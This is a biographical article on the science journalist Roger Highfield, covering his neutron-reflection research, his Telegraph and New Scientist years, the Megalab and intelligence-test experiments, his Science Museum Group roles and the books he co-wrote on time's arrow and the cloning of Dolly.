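# Roger Highfield: from Oxford chemistry to science director of the Science Museum Group

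## How did an Oxford chemist become a newspaper science editor?

Roger Highfield (born 1958) is a British science journalist, author and museum executive. He trained as a chemist at Oxford, spent 22 years at The Daily Telegraph, a national newspaper, and then edited the weekly magazine New Scientist. Since 2011 he has worked for the Science Museum Group, the public body that runs the Science Museum in London and national museums in Manchester, York, Bradford and Shildon. On his website, he describes himself as 80 per cent executive at the museum group and 20 per cent author, journalist and broadcaster.

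The dates below come from the CV Highfield publishes and, for the museum posts, from *Roger Highfield*, a profile in the online staff directory The Org.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1980–83 | Doctoral research in chemistry, Oxford |
| 1983–84 | Clinical reporter, Pulse |
| 1984–86 | News editor, Nuclear Engineering International |
| 1986 | Technology correspondent, The Daily Telegraph |
| 1987 | Technology editor, The Daily Telegraph |
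| 1988–2008 | Science editor, The Daily Telegraph |
| 2008–11 | Editor, New Scientist |
| 2011–19 | Director of external affairs, Science Museum Group |
| 2019– | Science director, Science Museum Group |

### Neutrons and a soap film

The Space Race of the 1960s inspired Highfield as a boy, according to the Longitude Prize's *Roger Highfield*. He began studying chemistry at Oxford in 1976 and stayed on for a doctorate under the physical chemist R. K. Thomas. His thesis, "Neutron scattering from chemical species" (1983), was about thin films. The work also took him to the consumer-goods company Unilever, Southampton University, and the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, whose research reactor supplies neutron beams to visiting scientists.

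He worked on neutron reflection, a technique that bounces a beam of neutrons off a surface or thin film at a shallow angle to learn its thickness and composition. Slow neutrons behave as waves, and they reflect, refract and interfere much as light does. But while glass and water have a refractive index above one for light, most materials have an index very slightly below one for neutrons, as Penfold and Thomas (1990) explain in *The application of the specular reflection of neutrons*. Roughly speaking, the nuclei in the material act like a low step. A neutron that arrives steeply has enough motion towards the surface to get over the step, but one that arrives at a very shallow angle does not, and the material then reflects the whole beam if it is thick enough.

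The angle at which this total reflection begins follows from the refractive index. Ignoring absorption, the index is n = 1 − λ²Nb/2π, where λ is the neutron's wavelength, N is the number of nuclei in a given volume and b, the scattering length, measures how strongly each nucleus scatters neutrons. At the critical angle θc, measured from the surface, the cosine of the angle equals n. For small angles the cosine is close to 1 − θ²/2, so the ones cancel and what remains is

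θc = λ√(Nb/π)

For silicon, the Uppsala physicist Adrian Rennie gives Nb as 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ per square ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With neutrons of wavelength 10 ångströms, θc is 0.0081 radians, or about 0.47 degrees. So the experimenter has to work at angles of a degree or so, with a narrow beam and a very flat sample.

A soap film is a more awkward target than a block of silicon. It has air on both sides, and it can be so thin that part of the neutron wave leaks straight through, even at angles where a thick slab would reflect everything. What the experimenter measures is the reflectivity, meaning the fraction of the beam that comes back, and how it changes with angle or wavelength. Waves from the front and back of the film interfere, as light does in the colours of a bubble. For a film with the same medium on each side, Penfold and Thomas give an approximation that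 holds away from the critical angle:

R ≈ (16π²m²/κ²) exp(−κ²σ²)

Here κ is (4π/λ) sin θ, m is the film's total scattering power per unit area and σ measures how widely the scattering material spreads through the film's depth. The strength of the reflection at small κ therefore gives the amount of material, and the rate at which the reflection fades as κ grows gives the thickness. The curve doesn't determine a unique structure, so the chemist proposes one, computes the curve it would produce and compares that with the measured curve. Swapping ordinary hydrogen for deuterium, its heavier form, helps a good deal, because the two scatter neutrons very differently and the swap can make one component of the film stand out.

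Highfield and five co-authors, including Thomas, had assessed the method in "Critical reflection of neutrons. A new technique for investigating interfacial phenomena" (1981). They calculated how reflectivity should vary with angle for several kinds of surface, including "black films", soap films that have drained until they are too thin to reflect visible light. The soap-film experiment came out in February 1984 as "Critical reflection of neutrons from a soap film", in the *Journal of Colloid and Interface Science*. By then Highfield had left research for journalism.

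That paper is the basis for a claim in nearly all his biographies, that he was "the first person to bounce a neutron off a soap bubble". Edge, a website for essays by scientists, places the feat at the Institut Laue-Langevin, and his employer, the Science Museum Group, repeats the claim. But the paper has eight authors, with Highfield listed first, and it concerns a soap film, not a bubble. Reflecting neutrons was not new either, since the physicist Enrico Fermi and his co-workers had reported total reflection of slow neutrons decades earlier. The "first" is still plausible, because the same group had presented the technique as new only three years before, with soap films among its intended targets, and Penfold and Thomas still described concerted work on surfaces as recent in 1990. The claim comes from biographical notes, most of which probably go back to Highfield himself, and it would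 be fairer to say that he was first author in a team that was probably the first to reflect neutrons off a soap film.

### From the trade press to the Telegraph

Highfield's first job in journalism was at Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, where he was clinical reporter from 1983 to 1984. He then became news editor of Nuclear Engineering International. These jobs added to his doctorate in neutron scattering experience reporting on medicine and nuclear power, two subjects that national newspapers cared about. He also lists freelance work in the 1980s for the Economist, the Guardian, New Scientist, the Sunday Times and the Observer.

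The Telegraph hired Highfield in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. When he left, his colleagues made him a joke front page, The Daily Telegraph's *Roger steps off the treadmill*. In one of its stories, he is touring a Scandinavian nuclear plant when the alarms go off, and the engineers find that the fallout is coming from outside. According to the story, he got his job at the paper because he was the only man in the country who could explain radioactivity to laymen. The page also blames Chernobyl for his baldness, so it can't be taken as evidence of why he was hired. But the dates fit, and the notes to a podcast interview, Lab Matters' *From Neutron Physics to Science Journalism* (2026), confirm that he covered the disaster's aftermath. Five years after the disaster, Highfield (1991) reported in *Chernobyl* on a 1,500-page study of its health effects by 200 experts from 25 countries.

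Highfield joined the paper in 1986 as technology correspondent, became technology editor in 1987 and science editor in 1988, and left in 2008. Accounts of his time there differ slightly, mostly because they conflate his 22 years on the staff with his 20 as science editor. The Org gives 1988 to 2008 for the editorship, which agrees with his CV, and the publisher's note in Penguin Random House's *Roger Highfield* dates his Telegraph articles from 1986. The spoof front page slightly overstates his tenure as science editor at "more than two decades".

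The Academy of Medical Sciences credits him with establishing the paper's science page. He also founded a competition for young science writers and a photography competition called Visions of Science. In 1992, by his own account, he put the playwright Tom Stoppard in touch with "the professor who put chaos into biology", and a year later he reviewed the resulting play, *Arcadia*. He wrote six books over the same two decades, some of them with scientists. The most unusual thing he helped to start was a series of mass experiments, studies that recruit thousands of members of the public through newspapers, magazines, television or the web.

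### Megalab and the Truth Test

In *Be a boffin for a day!*, published in the Telegraph on 2 February 1994, Highfield (1994) invited readers to propose experiments for "Megalab UK", a joint venture of the newspaper, the government, BBC Radio 1 and Tomorrow's World, the BBC's weekly television programme on science and technology. Anyone could enter, but proposals had to fit on one side of A4 paper and be submitted within a week. Highfield put the potential audience at 18 million, almost a third of the population, by adding together the three outlets' audiences. Experiments could use telephone lines, a Gallup poll, a questionnaire, or the junior science minister as a test subject. They also needed a purpose, and Highfield judged a survey of who can roll their tongue, or whose urine smells after asparagus, "more interesting than useful". He sat on the judging panel with the science minister,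 William Waldegrave, the biologist Anne McLaren and John Durant of the Science Museum.

The organisers also emailed the appeal to thousands of scientists, when email was still new in 1994. One message reached Richard Wiseman, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire who was studying lying. On a podcast, Nudge's *Prof Wiseman* (2026), he recalled suggesting that leading politicians each lie and tell the truth on television, to find out which party had the best liars. The judges chose his idea, but the politicians all refused. Sir Robin Day, a famous political interviewer, agreed to stand in.

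Wiseman interviewed Day twice about his favourite film. In the first interview Day named *Gone with the Wind*, which he thought a "crashing bore". In the second he truthfully named *Some Like It Hot*. On the morning of Friday 25 March Radio 1 broadcast the sound and the Telegraph printed the text, and that evening Tomorrow's World showed the footage. Each time, people rang one of two numbers to say which interview they thought was the lie. The television team had about five to seven minutes to take the calls and had to announce the answer within the half-hour programme, according to Watts's (1994) preview in the Independent, *Media 'lies' face ultimate test of truth*.

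| Medium | What people had to go on | Share who picked the lie |
|---|---|---|
| BBC Radio 1 | Voice only | 73.4% |
| The Daily Telegraph | Printed transcript | 64.2% |
| Tomorrow's World | Voice and picture | 51.8% |

The number of participants is less clear. Watts reported the next day, in *'Politicians lie better on television'*, that 87,000 television viewers had called in. Wiseman remembers about 30,000 calls to the programme. His university, the University of Hertfordshire, puts the total at over 40,000 in *Mass participation experiments and public engagement* and adds that the results appeared in the journal Nature. Perhaps more people rang than the team could count in those few minutes, but that is a guess.

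Wiseman argues that viewers watch the face and hands, which a practised liar can control, while listeners and readers have to focus on the words. Day's words did contain clues. He used about 40 words when lying and nearly twice as many when telling the truth. He said "I" twice when lying and seven times when telling the truth, and he admitted to having forgotten something only in the truthful interview.

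On any of the counts, the gaps between the media are far too big to be chance. If 30,000 people had guessed at random, the result would have landed within about 0.6 of a percentage point of 50 per cent nineteen times in twenty. But the medium may not have caused the gaps, because Radio 1 listeners, Telegraph readers and Tomorrow's World viewers differed in other ways. The participants were also self-selected, as the programme's producer, Anne Laking, conceded beforehand. The lie came first each time, so people who tended to pick the first interview as the lie would have seemed good at detecting lies. The whole test relied on a single liar, who had made his career on television.

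Later research supports only part of the conclusion. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (2021) cites a meta-analysis in which the psychologists Bond and DePaulo pooled many earlier studies. They found that people were worst at detecting lies from pictures alone and best when they had sound, with or without pictures. Adding pictures to sound therefore does not generally reduce accuracy, as it seemed to on Tomorrow's World. The safest reading is that radio listeners could tell when Robin Day was lying, but callers who had watched him on television could not.

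*'MegaLab UK'* (Wiseman, 1996) describes a second experiment, which used television and a newspaper to test whether first or last impressions count for more in an interview. Wiseman defended both experiments as science as well as spectacle, arguing that researchers rarely get to work with such large cross-sections of the public or with real broadcasts. He also thought they taught people how an experiment is designed. This claim is easier to support, because anyone who rang in had taken part in a comparison of three conditions and could read the result the next morning.

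### Writing for the reader

Highfield drew on these experiments when he explained his trade to scientists. In *Selling Science to the Public* (Highfield, 2000), an essay for the journal Science, he described his hunt for news that would interest Telegraph readers and suggested that researchers could learn from the journalist's obsession with the reader. He concluded that good communication begins by speaking to a basic human need. In March 2013, the Guardian interviewed him about science writing under the headline "Grab them with your first sentence".

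His own newspaper work shows what he meant. The Megalab article opens with "Your ideas are wanted" and mentions the Pulfrich effect only much further down. This is an illusion of depth that a London professor hoped to study using the snow on an untuned television. The 1991 Chernobyl piece starts with a plume of radioactivity that instruments could detect around the globe, then turns to the Vienna conference and its long report.

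The spoof front page includes a tribute under the name of Charles Moore, a former editor of the paper, who remembers Highfield as "unbelievably hard-working" and always fighting for space for science, with more stories ready if any came free. Moore's one complaint is that Highfield ran his stories past the scientists in them, "which I didn't know about and would have put a stop to", though he admits that the scientists "all loved him for it". The tribute sits among invented quotations, so it deserves some caution, but it reads as sincere. The Academy of Medical Sciences likewise praises Highfield for working closely with leading scientists and making sure of his facts. Many editors forbid reporters to show sources a story before publication because the sources may try to soften it, but doing so also catches mistakes when a reporter is explaining someone else's experiment.

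## What did he do at New Scientist and the Science Museum Group?

Highfield edited New Scientist from 2008 to 2011. He redesigned the magazine and introduced two sections, Aperture for striking photographs and Instant Expert for guides to the basics of a field. The best-documented episode of his editorship is a quarrel over a cover.

### "Darwin was wrong"

The New Scientist issue of 24 January 2009 came out less than three weeks before the 200th anniversary of Charles Darwin's birth. Its cover showed a tree with the words "Darwin was wrong" and, in smaller type, "cutting down the tree of life". Inside, Graham Lawton, a staff journalist, explained why some biologists had given up Darwin's picture of evolution as a tree, in which species branch off from common ancestors.

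The trouble comes from horizontal gene transfer, the movement of DNA between organisms that are not parent and offspring, which happens often in bacteria. To draw a family tree from DNA, biologists compare the same gene in several species and assume, roughly, that more differences mean a more distant common ancestor. If genes passed only from parent to offspring, trees drawn from different genes should mostly agree. But if a bacterium picks up a gene from a distantly related species, a tree drawn from that gene will put the two species side by side, while trees drawn from their other genes keep them far apart. After enough transfers, no single tree gives the history of every gene, and a web becomes a better picture. *Darwin's Tree of Life May Be More Like a Thicket* (2009), a news item on PhysOrg.com, summarised Lawton's article along these lines.

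The magazine's editorial went further, claiming that most biologists now accepted that the tree "is not a fact of nature" but something people impose on it. The editorial also predicted that creationists would quote the issue out of context, and said that biologists were not abandoning evolution.

The Texas State Board of Education held a hearing on whether schools should have to teach the "weaknesses" of evolution. Barbara Cargill, a board member who wanted them to, cited Lawton's article as one of several "significant challenges" to the theory, according to the Canadian weekly The Coast. Observers from the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, said she waved a copy of the cover as she spoke.

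Four well-known defenders of Darwin then wrote to the magazine: the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the biologists Jerry Coyne, Richard Dawkins and PZ Myers. In *Darwin was right* (2009), they called the cover false and inflammatory. They argued that gene transfer complicates the tree, but all life still descends from one or a few early forms. They compared the tree to a banyan, which is tangled near the ground, where roots from its branches thicken into extra trunks, but still branches higher up. In most species other than bacteria, transfer is too rare to obscure the branching pattern. On his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Coyne asked in *Darwin proclaimed wrong AGAIN; we fight back!* (2009) whether anyone seriously expected to find that humans are more closely related to gibbons than to chimpanzees. The four also pointed out that the magazine had predicted in its own editorial how creationists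 would use the cover.

Not every biologist was satisfied with the letter either. In Sandwalk's *Blunt Talk from Four Evolutionists* (2009), Larry Moran accepted that life's early history looks like a web but called the magazine's attempt to link this to Darwin "cheap opportunism". One of his readers objected to placing the problem at the "base" of the tree, because bacteria and other single-celled organisms are alive today, still exchange genes and make up most of the diversity of life. In *The practice of classification and the theory of evolution* (2009), Doolittle attributed the disagreement partly to the phrase "tree of life", which can mean a way of classifying organisms, a record of their history or a hypothesis about how evolution works. He argued that for Darwin it was a hypothesis, and that gene transfer among bacteria and similar microbes counts against it.

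So Darwin was wrong in a sense, though he knew nothing about bacterial genes. But few people who saw the cover on a newsstand would have thought it was about bacteria. Lawton himself wrote that nobody was yet arguing that the tree had outlived its usefulness for animals and plants. In Friends of Darwin's *Dead trees*, a letter to the magazine, a reader contrasted that sentence with the cover and added that New Scientist had promised only a week earlier to try to stop sexing up its headlines. The cover claimed far more than the article, which was mostly defensible.

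Lawton answered the critics on Myers's blog. Why Evolution Is True's *The New Scientist has no shame–again!* (2009) reproduces his defence, that "the cover is designed to sell the magazine". He argued that sober covers sell fewer copies, so fewer people would have read his article and learned something about evolution. The University of Waikato's biology blog quotes a similar defence by a New Scientist editor, apparently Lawton, who thought it better for a million people to read a "dumbed down science rag" than for a few hundred to read real science. The magazine printed the letter from Dennett and the others, and another from a reader who noted that physicists had not complained in November 2008, when the magazine promised on its cover to explain why Einstein was wrong about relativity. That comparison ignores the politics, since no school board was debating whether to teach the weaknesses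 of relativity.

None of these defences is in Highfield's name. Coyne thought at first that Highfield seemed "chastened" by the complaints. But in March 2009 New Scientist reused the cover in an advertisement. Coyne blamed Highfield personally and suggested that scientists refuse to write for the magazine. It is hard to tell how far Highfield agreed with Lawton's reasoning, but as editor he was responsible for the cover.

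The argument resumed in Why Evolution Is True's *New Scientist defends bad science* (2010). The magazine had published an essay in which the palaeontologist Keith Bennett played down natural selection. When it then asked Coyne to comment on something else, he refused. An editor, whom Coyne doesn't name, replied that Bennett had presented the same ideas in a keynote talk to a room full of experts without loud protest. The editor also defended the magazine's coverage of the tree of life, which he said had a large critical literature and was the subject of a major project at a leading British biology department. A magazine, he wrote, "can only report what we see and hear going on around us". Coyne answered that it should still tell readers when a view is controversial. Coyne has the stronger argument, because readers have no other way of knowing how many biologists agree with Bennett. But the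 editor offered to publish a rebuttal, and Coyne declined. In Why Evolution Is True's *New Scientist* (2020), Coyne granted that the cover was not meant to dismiss the whole of Darwin's theory.

### The intelligence test

Highfield kept running mass experiments after Megalab. At New Scientist he worked with the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Adam Hampshire on an online intelligence test. Owen and Highfield (2010) introduced the idea to the magazine's readers that October in *The 12 pillars of wisdom*. They wrote that intelligence has no agreed definition and no absolute measure like those for height and weight, and they proposed to build it up from its component parts.

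Anyone could go online, take 12 short tests of memory, reasoning, attention and planning, and answer questions about their background and habits. More than 100,000 people took part, and the researchers analysed the results of about 44,600. They also scanned the brains of 16 volunteers taking the same tests. Hampshire, Highfield, Beth Parkin and Owen published the study as "Fractionating Human Intelligence" in the journal Neuron in December 2012.

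They challenged g, the "general factor" of intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have long summed up this pattern in a single number. Hampshire and his co-authors found that three components described the online scores better: short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. In the scanner, tests that relied on memory activated different brain networks from those that relied on reasoning. The researchers concluded that intelligence comes from several separate systems, each with its own capacity.

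But if the systems are separate, why do scores on different tests go up and down together? The paper's answer is that most tests use more than one system. A made-up example shows how this works. Let M be a person's memory and R their reasoning, and suppose that the two are completely unrelated. Two tests use them in different proportions:

Test 1 = 0.8M + 0.3R + chance

Test 2 = 0.3M + 0.8R + chance

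If M, R and the test scores all have a variance of one, and the chance parts are unrelated to everything else, the correlation between the tests is (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.48. That is quite a strong link, and a statistician could read it as a sign of general intelligence, even though the example contains none. The researchers ran simulations based on their brain scans and argued that this kind of overlap accounts for g.

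They used the questionnaire as a further check. Older people, for instance, did much worse on memory and reasoning, while people who were often anxious did worse on short-term memory in particular. They reasoned that age and anxiety should affect all the components in the same way if the components were one ability. These are correlations among people who volunteered to take an intelligence test, so they can't show that anxiety harms memory.

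The study's obvious weakness is that it scanned only 16 people. *How Intelligent is IQ?*, a commentary in the American science magazine Discover, doubted that one such study could overturn the case for g, which is based on test scores, although the study lent some weight to the other side. The commentary also questioned how much the dispute mattered. It argued that basketball takes both height and agility, yet it still makes sense to talk about someone's aptitude for basketball. Similarly, if every test needs both memory and reasoning, the sum of the two is in effect a g score.

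Specialists were harsher. Richard Haier and colleagues, who favour a theory that ties intelligence to a network of frontal and parietal brain areas, said the study had methodological flaws and was conceptually confused. The authors replied in 2014 that they had asked different questions from Haier's and that the study had no serious flaws. That year they also answered another group of psychologists, who had defended a model with g at the top.

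The correlation of 0.48 in the example above would also appear if each test drew on a single general ability with a weight of about 0.69, since 0.69 squared is roughly 0.48. A correlation between tests therefore fits both explanations, which makes the dispute hard to settle. The case against a single factor needed the brain scans, and these came from only 16 people, although tens of thousands took part online. The study gave good reasons to doubt that g must be one thing in the brain, but it didn't rule it out.

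### Two jobs at the museum

By the time the study appeared, Highfield had changed jobs. In the Huo Family Foundation's *In Conversation With…Roger Highfield, Science Director at the Science Museum* (2021), he said he had "never thought in a million years" that he would have a career in a museum. He has held two posts at the museum, with different duties.

As director of external affairs from 2011 to 2019, he was responsible for advocacy, press and marketing. He described some of this work on the Science Museum's blog. He reported on the Queen opening the Information Age gallery by sending her first tweet, and on a visit by the actor Benedict Cumberbatch, who was preparing to play Alan Turing. He spent a day with the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov for the launch of an exhibition on Soviet spaceflight. He also still did some journalism. At the Hay Festival he interviewed the physicist Andre Geim about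 graphene, the subject of a forthcoming exhibition in Manchester, and he wrote about a Commons vote to legalise a new form of reproductive medicine.

As science director since 2019, he has helped to develop ideas for exhibitions, reported on new research and kept up the museum's links with scientists. His later articles for the Science Museum cover subjects such as quantum computers, the origin of Earth's water and an attempt to write human genomes from scratch. Some accompany exhibitions, including one about wheat in a warming world for Future of Food and one about the physicist Émilie Du Châtelet for a show on science at Versailles. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Roger Highfield OBE HonFREng FMedSci*, his book *Virtual You*, written with the chemist Peter Coveney, led to a virtual heart exhibit in the museum's Engineers gallery.

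He was still science director in July 2026, when the Science Museum Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) listed him as a member of the Group Executive. This senior management team allocates resources and develops exhibitions and programmes for the group's museums, which received 4.2 million visits in 2025-26. Sir Ian Blatchford, the group's director and chief executive, chairs it. The Academy of Medical Sciences mistakenly gives Highfield Blatchford's title, "Director of The Science Museum Group".

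### Our Future Planet

Highfield wrote the first proposal for Our Future Planet, an exhibition about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air or stop it getting there. The pandemic delayed its opening from 2020 to 19 May 2021. The exhibition began with forests and other natural stores of carbon, then covered machines. One was a "mechanical tree", whose artificial leaves spread out to collect carbon dioxide from the air and then retract.

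Highfield told the Huo Family Foundation that this device was 1,000 times more efficient at capturing carbon than a real tree. If a real tree takes up about 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, the machine would take up about 20 tonnes. The world emits about 37 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so cancelling that out would take nearly two billion machines, plus the energy to run them and somewhere to put the gas.

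Some climate activists object to the whole theme because they fear that the promise of removing carbon later will give governments and companies an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels now. Highfield, who had covered climate change since the late 1980s, had heard this objection before. He recalled that in the 1990s people saw carbon capture as "a sinister plot" by the fossil-fuel industry to avoid cutting emissions. He accepts that it won't solve the problem alone but thinks it is important. The interview was friendly, since the foundation was among the museum's supporters, and he didn't have to explain how to prevent a useful technology from becoming an excuse to delay those cuts.

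Shell, an oil and gas company, helped pay for the exhibition, which made the objection much stronger. Campaigners and some scientists said the museum was helping Shell look like part of the solution. In July 2021 Channel 4 News reported that the museum had agreed in its contract not to damage Shell's reputation. The museum replied that it kept full editorial control, and Blatchford argued that energy companies have the money and engineering skill needed to move away from fossil fuels. That October Chris Rapley, a climate scientist and former director of the Science Museum, resigned from its advisory board over oil and gas sponsorship.

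Editorial control is a reasonable answer to the charge that Shell dictated the exhibition's content, but it doesn't address the campaigners' main complaint, that Shell's name was on the walls. The museum does need outside money: even in 2025–26, government grant made up only about 55 per cent of the group's income. That explains why it looks for sponsors, but not why an exhibition about carbon dioxide needed an oil company as a sponsor.

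### COVID-19

The pandemic closed the museum and cut off its income from visitors. Highfield returned to journalism, writing a series of long articles about the science of COVID-19 for the group's website. In 2021 he also organised a special issue of the Royal Society journal Interface Focus, titled "COVID-19: science, history, culture and imagination".

### Honours and appointments

Most of Highfield's honours are for explaining science to the public.

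| Year | Honour | Reason or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Wilkins-Bernal-Medawar Lecture, Royal Society | He spoke on "Heroes of Science" |
| 2020 | Fellow of the Academy of Medical Sciences | Communicating complex medical issues widely and accurately |
| 2022 | OBE, New Year Honours | Services to public engagement with science |
| 2023 | Honorary president, Association of British Science Writers | Succeeded Pallab Ghosh of the BBC |
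| 2024 | Honorary Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering | Its profile cites his museum work, journalism and books |
| 2025 | David Attenborough Award, Royal Society | "Vast contributions to public engagement with science" |

The Attenborough award came with a prize lecture, "The battle for reality". The Royal Academy of Engineering also credits him with a British Press Award and four awards from the Association of British Science Writers, of which he is now honorary president.

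Some of his appointments let him influence research as well as discuss it publicly. He is a member of the Medical Research Council, which funds medical research with public money. He is also a visiting professor at the Dunn School of Pathology in Oxford and in the chemistry department at University College London. SXSW London's *Roger Highfield OBE* describes both as professorships of public engagement, so they don't mean he has returned to laboratory research.

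## What did he write with scientists, and how well has it stood up?

Highfield wrote six of his ten books with working scientists. The scientist brings a body of research, usually along with strong opinions, and Highfield helps turn it into a book for people with no training in the subject.

It is harder to say who wrote which sentences. *The Arrow of Time* (1990) is written from both authors' point of view, and Highfield's co-author, Peter Coveney, had also trained as a chemist at Oxford. In *After Dolly* (2006) and *SuperCooperators* (2011), the scientist tells the story as "I". Publishers Weekly's review of *After Dolly* describes the cloning pioneer Ian Wilmut as "assisted by Highfield". Clegg (2007), himself a science writer, thought Wilmut supplied the first-hand expertise and Highfield the guidance that made it readable, and added that books by scientists are often dull. Reviewers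 see only the finished book, so I can only guess, but Highfield was probably a full partner in the first book and closer to a credited ghostwriter in the other two.

### The Arrow of Time

Coveney was a lecturer in physical chemistry at the University of Wales when he and Highfield took on an old puzzle in physics. Newton's law for a moving particle is

m d²x/dt² = F(x)

where m is the mass, x the position and F the force. To run time backwards, replace t with −t. The velocity changes sign, but the acceleration changes sign twice and so stays the same. If the law allows a motion, it also allows that motion in reverse, and a film of two colliding billiard balls looks fine either way round. A film of milk mixing into coffee does not. Heat flows from hot to cold, people age, and most chemical reactions in a test tube settle down and stay settled. The second law of thermodynamics sums this up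 by stating that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, doesn't fall.

The standard answer goes back to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann and relies on counting. Suppose a gas fills a box, and each of its N molecules is equally likely to be in the left or right half. The chance of finding them all on the left is 1 in 2ᴺ. For ten molecules that is 1 in 1,024, and for a hundred it is about 1 in 10³⁰. A real box holds vastly more than a hundred, so a gas that starts on the left will spread out, and nobody will ever see it go back.

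But the counting works the same way in both directions of time. If a gas is half spread out now, most arrangements of its molecules lead to a more even spread later, but most also came from a more even spread earlier, which is usually not what happened. To get the past right, a physicist has to add that the gas started in a corner. Someone or something put it there using energy from an even more ordered source, and that order can be traced back to the early universe.

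Coveney and Highfield wanted a deeper explanation of irreversibility than a special starting point. According to the Kirkus review of *The Arrow of Time*, they looked for an objective basis for it and found one in chaos theory and the work of the Nobel prizewinning chemist Ilya Prigogine. In a 1988 article in Nature, Coveney had already quoted a maxim of Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers that "Irreversibility is either true on all levels or on none". If that is right, averaging over many molecules cannot produce irreversible behaviour from reversible laws, and the laws themselves need to change.

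Prigogine sketched the change he had in mind in Times Higher Education's *Time for an illusion* (1996). In ordinary mechanics, every step forward in time has an inverse that undoes it, so the steps form what mathematicians call a group. Prigogine argued that chaotic systems and large systems of interacting parts need a semigroup, in which steps can be combined but need not have an inverse. In diffusion, for example, a ripple of wavenumber k in the concentration of a dye shrinks by a factor of exp(−Dk²t) over time t, where D measures how fast the dye spreads. Running the equation backwards makes the finest ripples grow without limit.

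The philosopher Huw Price reviewed the book for Nature in *Past and future* (1990), and Coveney and Highfield replied in the journal in April 1991. Price and Prigogine later set out the two positions at greater length. In *The Thermodynamic Arrow*, Price argues against theories that explain rising entropy by a mechanism that pushes it up. Such a theory needs two asymmetries, a one-way mechanism and an ordered past, because a mechanism that only stops entropy from falling has no visible effect if entropy is already at its maximum. Boltzmann's counting argument needs only the ordered past. Price also argues that the extra mechanism is unnecessary, because almost every possible arrangement of the gas molecules in an open bottle leads to the gas escaping without it.

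Prigogine, reviewing a book by Price, agreed with part of this. Physicists who explain the arrow of time by statistics alone apply an argument to the future that would work equally well for the past, and in Price's words "the asymmetry they get out is just the asymmetry they put in". Price concludes that the asymmetry lies in how the universe started, but Prigogine thought it had to be in the dynamics. He argued that diffusion is as real as the motion of the planets and that physicists can measure its rate as precisely, so a theory that traces the flow of time to a human point of view must be incomplete. That seems unfair to Price, who denies that time itself has a direction but not that gases spread or that entropy has a real slope.

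Chaos is a weak point in the book's case. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Arrow of Time* complained that the solution was "plucked like a rabbit from the hat of chaos theory" without proofs as strong as the exposition. The Belgian physicist Jean Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, criticized Prigogine's popular books for a related reason. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction fails, but the system can still follow an exact, reversible law. For example, a billiard ball on a table full of obstacles soon becomes impossible to predict. Prigogine would describe it by a probability spread over the table, but anyone who looks finds the ball in one place.

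Bricmont also gives a toy model, due to the mathematician Mark Kac, that shows one-way behaviour in a system with reversible rules. Arrange n white balls in a circle and mark m of the gaps between them. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise, and it switches between white and black if it crosses a mark. For most ways of placing the marks, the excess of white over black, as a share of all the balls, after t steps is close to

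(1 − 2m/n)ᵗ

With one gap in ten marked, the excess falls from 100 per cent to about 11 per cent in ten steps, so roughly 55 per cent of the balls are white. This looks like a gas settling down, although the rule is exact and reversible. After 2n steps every ball has crossed every mark twice and all are white again, but with as many balls as a gas has molecules, that would take longer than a human lifetime. The model isn't chaotic, since changing the colour of one ball never affects any other.

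Real gases are much harder to analyse. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, proved that Boltzmann's one-way equation for a thin gas follows from Newton's laws for tiny colliding spheres, over times long enough to derive the equations of fluid flow as well. A proof from the 1970s had worked only for very short times. Quanta Magazine (2025) described the result as the first complete derivation from particles to fluids in one such setting. The proof needs no new laws of motion. *The Hidden Second Law of Thermodynamics behind the Boltzmann-Grad Limit* (2026) argues that the proof's arrow of time comes from the mathematical set-up rather than the derivation, which is close to what Price had been saying.

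The book explains the puzzle well, but its solution has not held up. Physicists have not yet settled why the early universe was so ordered. Penguin's page for the book quotes the science writer John Gribbin recommending it as an "instant guide" to quantum theory, relativity and chaos, and that is probably the best use for it now.

### After Dolly

Wilmut had a different problem as an author, because his sheep was already famous and many people had the facts wrong. Dolly, born on 5 July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Lanza (2007) recalled in a review that the biologist Davor Solter had declared such cloning "biologically impossible" in the 1980s.

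The technique is nuclear transfer. Almost every cell in a sheep carries the same genes, but an udder cell uses only some of them. The Roslin team wanted an egg to reset an udder cell's genes to their state in a new embryo.

1. The team took cells from the udder of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe, grew them in a dish and then nearly starved them for several days, so that they stopped dividing. This put them in a state that the egg could reset more easily.
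2. They took unfertilised eggs from Scottish Blackface ewes and sucked out the chromosomes with a fine pipette.
3. They placed an udder cell against each emptied egg and applied pulses of electricity. The pulses fused the two cells and prompted the egg to start developing, as a sperm normally would.
4. They kept the embryos for about six days in the tied-off oviducts of other sheep, then transferred the healthiest to surrogate mothers.

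Dolly's white face suggested the cloning had worked, since her surrogate mother was a Blackface, and DNA tests confirmed that she matched the udder cells. She wasn't a perfect copy, because the small amount of DNA in her mitochondria came from the egg.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Eggs successfully fused with udder cells | 277 |
| Eggs or embryos recovered from the temporary hosts | 247 |
| Embryos fit to transfer | 29 |
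| Surrogate ewes | 13 |
| Live lambs | 1 |

The 277 were fused eggs, though people often quote the number as if it meant pregnancies or dead lambs. Most of the losses came in the first week, when the embryos were balls of cells. The success rate was about 0.4 per cent per fused egg, or 3.4 per cent per transferred embryo, which was enough to show that the method could work but far too low for anyone to consider trying it on people.

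The book *After Dolly* is written in Wilmut's voice, so it puts him at the centre of the story. The Independent's *After Dolly, by Ian Wilmut and Roger Highfield* accurately calls him the leader of the team. But in March 2006, shortly before the book came out, Wilmut told an employment tribunal that his colleague Keith Campbell deserved 66 per cent of the credit for Dolly. Campbell had worked out why the donor cells should stop dividing first.

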